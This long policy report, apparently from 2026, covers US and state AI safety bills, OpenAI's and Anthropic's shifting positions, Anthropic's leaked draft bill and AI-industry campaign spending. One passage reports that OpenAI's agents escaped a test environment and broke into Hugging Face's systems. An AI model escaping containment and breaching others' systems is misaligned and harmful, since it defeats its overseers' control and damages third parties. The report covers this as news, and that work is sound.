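The main federal proposal in the House began as a 269-page discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. They then split it into separate bills, including the FRONTIER Act, which covers catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced that bill on 23 July, with four other sponsors from both parties.

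The June draft would have made large frontier developers hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Companies could have been fined up to $1 million per day for each violation. Under the bill as introduced, licensed "independent verification organizations" would continually assess whether the largest developers' safety plans were adequate, according to BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that goes well beyond any state law described above.

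In exchange, states would lose much of their authority over frontier safety. The FRONTIER Act would stop them from adding their own requirements for risk transparency, audits and incident reports, though they could still protect consumers and children. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the wider package would also override state laws on how companies build AI models, and that this provision would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. Trahan's office said the provision would affect a Californian law requiring developers to summarise their training data. Musk's xAI had already sued California over that law. In September the FRONTIER Act was still in committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

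OpenAI supported a bill's requirement for independent audits of AI models, but not the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Gold and Wu (2026) report in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that the company was also the strongest industry supporter of separate talks in the Senate.

Those talks concerned a "duty of care" that would require developers to show they were taking reasonable precautions. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) could not establish what would count as reasonable. The senators were also discussing government auditors, a role for the federal courts in blocking dangerous models, and a limit on state laws covering some of the same risks. Trump suggested he would not sign new rules, so supporting the talks committed OpenAI to very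 little in the short term.

OpenAI's federal blueprint of June 2026 combines safety duties with preemption in much the same way. Khan finds that it describes preemption in far more detail than the methods for measuring dangerous capabilities, the thresholds or the institutions that would assess the models. Preemption would take effect as soon as the law did, while the safety regime would depend on tests and assessors that policymakers had yet to create.

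### OpenAI's change of position

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it was backing four more Californian bills. Lehane's essay *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* describes them:

- SB 813 would let California designate qualified organisations to assess AI risks.
- AB 1405 would set registration and independence rules for AI auditors.
- SB 1119 would require age checks, parental controls and independent audits for companion chatbots that children use.
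- AB 1864 would make companies that synthesise genes follow federal screening standards, as a safeguard against AI-assisted biological weapons.

He admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills before. He said the company had reconsidered because of a recent jump in what AI models could do.

This was a significant change for OpenAI, which had argued in 2024 that California should leave frontier safety to the federal government and had asked for relief from state laws in 2025. Lehane now wrote that until Congress acted, states should "fill the vacuum and raise the bar". He also wanted governments to agree on when development should slow or stop, sixteen months after Altman had told senators that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. A common standard for stopping is still quite different from the licences Altman proposed in 2023, but it is much closer to them than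 the company's 2025 position was.

Endorsing the four bills was a smaller concession by OpenAI than their number suggests. All four had already passed the legislature and were waiting for the governor, so OpenAI's support could no longer shape the text. Only SB 1119 would place substantial new duties directly on companies that run chatbots. The others mainly deal with assessors, auditors and gene-synthesis firms.

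OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but a more embarrassing event may also have influenced the company. In July, its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In his essay, Lehane supports requiring developers to promptly notify an organisation if a model breaches its security and reaches protected systems, a rule that would have applied to OpenAI that summer.

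The political situation had also changed. Congress had refused to bar state AI laws, and three large states had passed fairly similar ones. In its essay, OpenAI calls its new approach "reverse federalism", in which states converge on common rules and Congress later adopts them. The company has wanted one national standard since at least 2024, so its goal is much the same, but it now accepts stricter rules and pursues that standard through state laws.

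Lehane lists SB 53 among the legislation OpenAI has supported, and OpenAI's *Public policy agenda* describes the Californian, New York and Illinois laws as common frameworks the company supports. OpenAI does support these laws now, but its past support varied. It testified in Illinois for a bill that legislators had yet to pass, whereas its letter about California asked for other ways to comply.

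### What Anthropic asks for

Anthropic proposed its own rules in the Advanced AI Framework of June 2026. They would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The framework lists four risks to test for: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

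Each developer would publish a risk report at least every six months, covering the danger that remains with its safeguards in place. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted report, test the company's most capable models and publish a review. To discourage companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign them at random. A company that misled the public about its compliance would face penalties.

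Anthropic is less definite about how to stop a dangerous model and offers several options. An agency might be able to forbid a company to release new models until it corrected a violation, or might have to ask a court to forbid the releases. The agency might also be allowed to act on its own view of a danger only if the company had skipped a required step, or if the company's risk assessment or independent evaluation had found a significant risk. This limit would guard against political abuse but make the government depend heavily on the company and its evaluator.

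The framework is weaker than existing law on some points. Developers would have 15 days to report a critical incident, as in California, compared with 72 hours in New York and Illinois. On other points it goes much further than Anthropic did in 2024, when the company asked Wiener to remove a state agency from his bill and limit enforcement before harm occurred. Anthropic now wants a government agency that can act before a catastrophe. Amodei says this is because the risks have become concrete enough to regulate. The company also had greater doubts about a state agency than about a federal one, so its position has changed less than it first appears.

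The framework would let federal rules override state laws only on the specific frontier matters that Congress chose to regulate, even if those rules were strong enough to satisfy Anthropic. Complying with the federal rules would not protect a company from lawsuits under state law. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the bill text Anthropic circulated that autumn did not fully match this position, and the company's head of federal affairs promised to revise the preemption language.

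Amodei went further in September, proposing three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, governments would require every frontier developer to host outside evaluators, as Anthropic had promised to do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

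He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because researchers couldn't have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. They can learn more from today's models, so an extra year or two could make a large difference.

The legislators who wrote the three state laws had made a similar request earlier in the month. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that Wiener, Bores and the Illinois representative Daniel Didech asked the companies to negotiate a pacing agreement that outsiders could verify. Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself. Musk endorsed the call but doubted that research would slow, and suggested that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Alberto's *The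 AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Hassabis also expressed support, while Trump rejected a slowdown.

Amodei's November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), comes closer to legislation by naming five elements a federal law should contain: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. In passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also wrote that federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and should leave existing liability intact.

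### Do they support rules only in general terms?

The table compares the positions on each measure. A dash means that the company took no prominent part or that its position is unclear.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Musk or xAI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Opposed classing general-purpose models as high-risk | — | Sought lighter duties for model makers | — | Law, with separate duties for such models |
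| SB 1047, California | Opposed | Won amendments, then gave qualified support | Opposed | Musk supported | Vetoed, 2024 |
| Ten-year bar on state laws | Had asked for relief from state rules | Opposed | Had asked for a federal override | — | Removed by the Senate, 2025 |
| EU code of practice | Signed | Signed | Signed with reservations | xAI signed the safety chapter | Published, 2025 |
| SB 53, California | Sought other ways to comply; now supports | Endorsed | — | — | Law, 2025 |
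| RAISE Act, New York | Supported the final version | Criticised the first version, supported the final one | — | — | Law, after amendments |
| SB 315, Illinois | Supported | Supported | Belongs to a trade group that opposed it | — | Law, effective 2027 |
| Massachusetts proposal | Supported audits, objected to 120-day evaluations | Supported | At odds with Anthropic | — | In negotiation, December 2026 |
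| FRONTIER Act | Supported audits, not the whole bill | Published its own conditions for preemption | — | — | In committee, September 2026 |
| Four California bills | Endorsed after passage | — | — | — | Sent to the governor, September 2026 |

The claim that these companies support regulation only in the abstract is no longer accurate, though it was fairly accurate for OpenAI until 2025. OpenAI testified for SB 315 while senators were still considering it. Anthropic has backed specific bills since SB 53. Its support for the Massachusetts rule is the strongest example, because the rule goes beyond other states' laws, two major competitors disagree with it and legislators have yet to settle the text.

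The criticism fits Google better. Hassabis has a detailed plan for a standards body, but Google has not visibly supported any American bill in the table. Musk's record is too limited to say much about. He backed SB 1047 when most of the industry opposed it, and his company later accepted Europe's safety chapter, but he has been much less prominent in later debates over state safety laws.

### Do they weaken specific rules?

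OpenAI and Anthropic have both at times sought to weaken AI regulation. OpenAI argued for a lighter regulatory classification in Europe. Anthropic's amendments to California's SB 1047 reduced what the state could do under the bill before a catastrophe, though Anthropic ended up closer to supporting the amended bill.

The other changes are harder to attribute. California legislators removed the audits from SB 53, and New York's governor insisted on a weaker RAISE Act, but many companies and trade groups were lobbying at the time. A developer that welcomed a weaker bill did not necessarily cause the change.

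Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have not always pushed for the weakest available rule. Both supported audits in Illinois that California had left out a year earlier. But OpenAI still objects to the most demanding state proposal, and both companies would accept some federal preemption, on different terms. Preemption could weaken regulation if the federal law is weak, by undoing requirements that these companies now say they support, but a strong law could cover developers in every state.

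Even a law that a company supports can have less effect than its text suggests. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its own Responsible Scaling Policy. He worries that a developer could similarly satisfy a requirement for risk reports without seriously trying to assess its risks.

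## What was in the AI safety bill that Anthropic drafted for Congress?

After Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework in June 2026, federal policymakers wanted to see the proposals written as a law. The company wrote a discussion draft, which is bill text that legislators can comment on before anyone introduces it, and shared it with a few congressional offices. Politico obtained the confidential draft and published it on 16 October. Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was circulating the text, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

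Many of the people who most wanted Anthropic to push for regulation disliked the draft bill. Within days the company promised to rewrite part of it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The draft is good evidence of what Anthropic was willing to accept, because the company wrote it in legal language for legislators, not the public.

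### What developers would have to do

Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* lists the bill's main duties. Frontier developers would have to set up safety frameworks, publish a transparency report for each new model, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department. They would also have to test their most powerful models, tell the public what they found and maintain a security programme.

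It is less clear which developers the bill covers. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, points to the size thresholds in the June framework, but the draft may have set different ones.

Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess the company and its models. The company could pay its evaluator directly, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that an evaluator who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. A slow assessment would therefore delay the warning.

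### When the government could stop a model

According to Business Today, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington to order a halt, and no other federal agency or official could suspend the model.

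Suppose a company's evaluator discovers that users can easily get round the safeguards on a model the company has released and obtain serious help with a biological weapon. The evaluator has three days after finishing the assessment to notify the department. Officials then have to make their own detailed case that the danger is imminent and large enough, and explain why only a halt would prevent it.

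According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. The judge would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode noticed that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running. The model would stay available unless the judge agreed with the department or the company withdrew it voluntarily.

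The hardest part to prove could be that the danger is "imminent." A model that helps people make biological weapons might be available for months before anyone tries to use such a weapon, and officials may know of no particular plot. A judge could reasonably find the danger serious but not imminent.

Some harmful models would never come before a judge. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) points out that fraud is not among the three causes, so the department could not use this power against a model that was very good at defrauding people, however much money they lost.

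### How it compares with the FRONTIER Act

The table compares Anthropic's draft with the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on catastrophic risk. The left-hand column draws on press summaries and on the lawyers and commentators who read the leaked draft. The right-hand column follows the bill's text.

| Subject | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves | Need a licence from the department |
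| Rulemaking | Almost none | Minimum standards within 180 days, with later updates |
| Causes of catastrophe | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, escape from the developer's control | Also chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and violence, extortion or theft by a model acting without human oversight |
| Emergency power | A court orders the halt | The Secretary of Commerce orders the halt, with review afterwards |
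| State laws | Overrides rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports, and stops states from suspending models over catastrophic risk | Overrides rules on the same three subjects |
| Security | Specific rules on company security | The published safety framework must cover protection of the model's weights |
| Access for auditors | Stronger rights to information | Access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably need |

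Both bills use a threshold of 50 people and $1 billion, figures that also appear in California's SB 53. An objection that this threshold is too high therefore also applies to the FRONTIER Act. The bills differ more in which causes count and who decides.

The FRONTIER Act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places more duties on larger developers. A "large" developer has earned over $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI in the past three years. It must publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year to check that it follows the framework. A "very large" developer has earned over $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. It must also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough. If Anthropic's draft kept the June thresholds, its evaluators would examine some companies that the FRONTIER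 Act's licensed verifiers would not.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license verifiers that were independent of the industry and had adequate methods. The official would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Anthropic's draft has no such licence. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. The lack of a licence is a serious gap because developers choose their own evaluators under both bills.

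The FRONTIER Act also leaves the technical methods to verifiers and regulators. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King praises this because the methods can change as AI does. Hashim objects that Anthropic's draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Because the draft would also override state laws, Congress would have to pass another law each time the rules needed tightening.

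But the FRONTIER Act has weaknesses. Officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so a dangerous model trained with less computing power might not be covered. Verifiers would also judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a company with a very useful model might be able to justify substantial risk.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order suspending the model in the biological weapons example, based on a preliminary finding. The order would take effect as soon as the company received it. The Secretary would normally give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this step if the danger was too imminent.

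That first order would expire after 45 days at most. The company could request a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would require a full written finding and would last 90 days, though the Secretary could renew it with a new finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who deliberately broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

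Anthropic's proposed ban on action by other federal agencies resembles a provision in the FRONTIER Act, which would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause. Under that bill, state attorneys general could still receive developers' reports and sue over violations, and states could still enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers. Anthropic's draft has exceptions for child safety and civil rights laws, but it would also ban states from suspending models, which would remove a way to stop a model when the federal government would not.

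Hashim, who is otherwise scathing about Anthropic's draft, thinks it improves on the FRONTIER Act in its security rules and its handling of containment failures and automated AI research. The improvement on automated research matters a lot, given how worried Anthropic and OpenAI are about AI systems building their successors. Bullock adds that the draft would keep evaluators in place continuously and give them better access to information, though he thinks the access clause may conflict with constitutional limits on searches. These two gains are probably modest, since the FRONTIER Act also requires ongoing assessment and a report at least every six months.

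### The critics and Anthropic's answer

The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan called the bill "astonishingly bad". Calvin said that parts of it made him "viscerally angry". He argued that passing it would leave people less protected from catastrophic risks than existing law does, because the draft makes it very hard for the federal government to stop a model and also takes that power away from the states.

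Hashim thought Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of its concern for safety. Mowshowitz suspected that the company was more afraid of the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than worried about whether the government could enforce them against everyone. He also objected to the timing, because he saw the bill as an attempt to override important state laws while Republicans still controlled Congress.

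Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to four criticisms in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces and disputes.

On preemption, Cimino said the draft left room for state laws on children, whistleblowers and liability. He promised to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down its models. He added that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any law that did not limit regulation. Mowshowitz answered that Anthropic had said it would accept preemption only in exchange for a very strong federal standard, and that the draft did not provide one.

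Cimino said that Anthropic wanted courts to act quickly when deciding whether to block a model, as they can in workplace safety or chemical emergencies. He thought the power to halt a model was substantial enough to need safeguards against abuse, but agreed that the burden of proof should not be so high that nobody ever used it. He added that the government would keep its export controls and other national security powers. Mowshowitz thought this was a bad comparison because mistakes with frontier AI may be irreversible. He noted that even under workplace safety law, the government can get a temporary court order without notifying the company first. He wanted the model taken down before the case was argued.

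Cimino conceded more on the risk threshold. He said that it came from California law and did not excuse companies from liability, but that it was probably time to reconsider it. Mowshowitz lists the fourth point under "updates". Hashim reports that Cimino suggested later policy proposals would deal with some of the other problems.

Bullock gave the draft its most sympathetic outside reading, calling it "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered. He agreed that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns. But he pointed out that those were the powers a president who disliked an AI company could most easily abuse, so even someone who took safety seriously might want to limit them.

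Anthropic had reason to worry about this, since the government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. The FRONTIER Act would not fully remove the danger, because courts could review the Secretary's first order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it. A hostile administration could therefore keep a model off the market for up to 45 days before a judge examined its reasons.

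Bullock's argument is a fairly good defence of involving a court, but a weaker explanation of the rest of the draft. Bullock thought it "kind of wild" that evaluators would need no licence. Fear of a hostile president is also a poor reason to stop states from suspending dangerous models. Anthropic's June framework had described a compromise in which the government could impose a temporary remedy that would lapse unless a court upheld it. That would have allowed a quick halt while limiting abuse, but the draft required a court order from the start.

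Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close*, citing Punchbowl's anonymous sources, reports that Anthropic had objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions under a Senate bill and had pushed for companies to disclose their risks publicly. If the report is right, the weak blocking power in the October draft was probably deliberate.

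### Did the draft break Anthropic's promise on state laws?

In June, Anthropic wrote that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate." Anthropic had always said it could accept some preemption of state law in exchange for a strong enough federal law, so proposing preemption did not by itself break the June promise. The dispute is about whether the October draft was strong enough.

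An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in the June framework. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, said the bill was weaker than the framework and, in some places, weaker than existing state laws. His examples included its reporting deadlines, the types of risk it covered and its treatment of models that companies use internally.

They can both be partly right because the framework left some choices open, such as whether evaluators would need licences and whether an agency would have to go to court to stop a model. The draft generally took the less strict options.

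But the draft does not meet the framework's condition for preemption, which was a federal law at least as strong as "the strongest measures proposed" in the framework. The clause against state suspensions is even harder to defend, given the framework's promise to keep preemption narrow.

### What has happened since

Anthropic does not appear to have published a revised bill. On 5 November, Baker Botts still described the text as an early, private draft.

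By then Democrats had won majorities in both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Under a new summary of the FRONTIER Act that Trahan released on 19 November, stricter state laws would remain in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the full text was not yet out.

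In his essay of 30 November, Amodei answers several of the objections to the October draft. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and government agencies or licensed outsiders to do the testing, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Companies would have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, and might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to help build its successors.

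According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, the government could also block internal training and use as well as commercial release, "subject to a defined administrative process". That phrase suggests an agency might be able to act without going to court first, though this would depend largely on how a bill defined the process.

These changes from the October draft are large and go well beyond the revisions Cimino had promised. But they are still principles, and the trouble in October began when Anthropic turned its principles into a bill. Anthropic also gave up less by conceding on state laws than it would have a month earlier, because the election had already made a bill overriding those laws much harder to pass.

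## How has money from AI developers entered election campaigns?

Two networks of political groups spent money in the November 2026 congressional elections to influence AI policy. Leading the Future, whose main donors are venture capitalists and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants a single set of light national rules. Public First, whose best-known donor is Anthropic, wants stricter rules. According to NDTV Profit, Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and Public First says it spent more than $63 million.

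### Leading the Future

Brockman, Andreessen Horowitz and others launched the super PAC Leading the Future in August 2025. They copied Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry had used to support friendly candidates in both parties and attack its critics. The Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* reports that Fairshake and its affiliates spent $133 million on congressional races in 2024 and ran ads about whatever mattered to voters. Leading the Future also runs ads about voters' concerns. Its ads for Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, called him a "MAGA warrior" who would lower everyday costs.

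Donors to the network usually give to Leading the Future, which must report their names to the Federal Election Commission. Leading the Future then passes the money to Think Big, which buys ads in Democratic contests, or to American Mission, which buys them in Republican ones. It sent each affiliate $10 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Anyone can use the filings to trace the money to a short list of donors, but nobody can tell which donor's money paid for which ad.

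The recipients of super PAC spending are harder to identify. *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports a complaint by the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, alleging that Think Big and American Mission sent over 90% of their spending through newly formed Delaware companies with no public presence. Leading the Future also funds Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) organisation that campaigns on AI policy.

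Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker built on election filings, records $80.8 million in contributions to the network's super PACs. Four people gave more than nine-tenths of that money. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave a combined $50 million, and Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million in September 2025.

### Brockman's gifts and OpenAI

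OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published on 1 June, states that the company has never given money to a super PAC, a candidate or a campaign. It says that the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity, and that OpenAI does not direct Leading the Future or have any view into its operations.

Brockman tied the gifts to OpenAI's mission, which he called "bigger than companies", in an interview with WIRED recounted in Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*. He wanted to help politicians who stood up for AI even though it was unpopular. The couple also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump.

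OpenAI's Lehane advised the founders of Leading the Future when they were setting it up. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that people in AI policy circles think he picked Josh Vlasto, one of the group's two leaders. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when asked. OpenAI said that Lehane was consulted at the start and has no current involvement. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, told Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of four entities that funded his project. Leading the Future replied that no group in the network had ever received money from OpenAI.

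The filings support OpenAI's account of the money, at least for the super PACs. Leamer may have been treating Brockman and his company as the same thing. But if the head of an affiliate thinks of OpenAI as a funder, politicians probably do too. Bruce Freed, who runs the nonpartisan Center for Political Accountability, told Inc. (2026) that contributions by top executives "can pose a serious risk to a company".

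OpenAI employees also objected, and pressed Lehane about the super PAC at a tense meeting in May. Leading the Future had said the Brockmans would give another $25 million in early 2026, but the money never came. In June, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt terrible about the distraction and had "no plans to donate more at this time", according to a New York Times report that Stan (2026) relays in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. He made no public announcement, and the news came out only on 30 September.

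*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) attributes Brockman's reversal to pressure from staff. NDTV Profit links it to anger after the New York primary described below, but Brockman wrote his message about twelve days before that vote. In July, a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC formed to oppose Leading the Future.

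### Public First Action

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, lead Public First. Its 501(c)(4) nonprofit, Public First Action, passes money to three super PACs. Public First PAC is bipartisan, Jobs and Democracy PAC backs Democrats, and Defending Our Values PAC backs Republicans.

When the nonprofit Public First Action passes a donor's money to a super PAC, the super PAC's filing lists only Public First Action as the source. Axios reported that Jobs and Democracy PAC received nearly $10 million this way in the second quarter of 2026.

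The filings list people who give directly to the super PACs. Amodei gave $1 million of his own money in May, and other Anthropic employees gave about $2.2 million, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) also lists $250,000 from a Google DeepMind employee and $5,000 from someone at OpenAI.

Anthropic gave $40 million of its own money to the nonprofit Public First Action in two gifts. When Anthropic (2026) announced the second gift, in July, it said that the nonprofit could not use either one to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office. Many news outlets had assumed that the first gift, in February, would pay for campaigning, and Bloomberg Government's headline said the company had pledged it to candidates. In April, Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed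 that Anthropic had barred the use of that gift to influence federal elections. The company disclosed this only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with a ban on political contributions by government contractors.

The restriction keeps Anthropic's money out of ads that ask for votes, and presumably helps the company comply with the contractor ban. It does much less to keep Anthropic from affecting elections, because if Anthropic covers Public First Action's staff, polling and policy costs, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns.

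Tax law makes this effect stronger. A 501(c)(4) organisation may not make election work its primary activity, which is usually interpreted to mean that it must spend less than half its money on elections. If Public First Action had $20 million from other donors and nothing from Anthropic, it could spend just under $10 million on elections. If Anthropic then gave $20 million for public education, the group could spend that as intended and put almost all of the other $20 million into elections. Its election budget would nearly double, although none of Anthropic's money would pay for campaign ads.

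The restriction still limits the group to some extent, because it can't use Anthropic's $40 million to rescue a candidate if other donors lose interest. But public education can look a lot like campaigning. Public First Action ran ads saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking people to call him about AI safeguards. Because the ads didn't tell anyone how to vote, tax rules don't necessarily treat them as political activity.

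The early confusion probably helped Public First as well. Transformer argued that the group looked like a credible match for Leading the Future as long as everyone thought Anthropic was paying for its campaigns.

### The Bores race

The networks fought hardest over New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, who wrote the state's RAISE Act, entered the Democratic primary there in October 2025. The district is so heavily Democratic that the primary winner was likely to win the seat.

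Think Big spent about $8 million against Bores. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) describes an early ad warning that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules. Other ads instead attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a contractor to the immigration authorities. Bores said he had left the company because of its work for those authorities, and pointed out that one of Palantir's founders was a donor to Leading the Future.

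Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores. Published totals for the race vary because they count different groups. Citing an analysis by The Intercept, Arab48's *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي تضخ ملايين الدولارات للتأثير في انتخابات الكونغرس الأميركي* (2026) gives a total of $21.3 million, close to the total in the filings for the two networks alone. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) also counts other pro-safety groups, which brings spending for Bores to $19 million.

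Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote. Think Big's money probably did not decide the result. Lasher was already expected to win, and he had $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York. Lasher also promised to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores, so Leading the Future's $8 million did not gain it a more favorable vote in Congress.

Kovacevich, the head of the trade group Chamber of Progress, told Fortune that the spending was partly a message to other politicians: Leading the Future would target anyone who led a push for regulation without the industry's input, and Public First would support them.

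The attack may have backfired. A week after the vote, Public First Action said it had raised $20 million in ten days, and its organisers attributed this to anger at the spending against candidates who favour regulation, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. By then, Leading the Future had endorsed the RAISE Act, the law whose author it was trying to defeat.

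### What the November results show

Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, and 41 had won when NDTV Profit published its count, with two races still uncalled. Public First backed 17, and 10 won. These success rates, about 85% and 59%, are a poor guide to which network spent its money better.

A group that supported 40 candidates with a 98% chance of winning each and eight with even chances would expect about 43 victories out of 48, even if its ads had no effect. Leading the Future's list was somewhat like this. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that the group mostly backed candidates in safe seats in the general election.

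Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, summarising WIRED, reports that most of the network's candidates in close races lost. The network spent $5.2 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost a seat that her party had expected to hold. Even her loss is weak evidence that the ads failed, since Republicans were losing all over the country that night.

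Public First backed winning House candidates including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who sponsored Colorado's AI law. But in Florida it backed the Republican Scott Singer, who lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Leading the Future had supported in his primary.

Both networks also backed likely winners earlier in the year. A CNBC article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu in July reported that 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won their primaries, as had every Public First candidate except Bores. Both networks supported Kevin Hern, who was seeking a Senate nomination in Oklahoma. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* described him as the front-runner.

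Money spent on a safe seat can still affect who wins it, because the primary may be close even when the general election is not. Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina narrowly won her primary with $1.6 million of help from Public First. The Intercept found that the two networks spent $50.7 million during the primaries and about $8.5 million afterwards. About 5% of their direct spending went to competitive general-election races.

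Winning candidates may also disappoint their backers. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the Republican governor-elect of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. But a network needs fewer loyal politicians to stop legislation than to pass it, because a few friendly senators can be enough to block or dilute a bill.

### Musk and Meta

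Elon Musk was by far the largest political spender among the heads of frontier developers. He spent more than $445 million on the election, nearly four times the two networks' combined spending. About $224 million of that supported Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races. But his spending is hard to count as advocacy for any particular AI policy, because so much of it supported one party generally.

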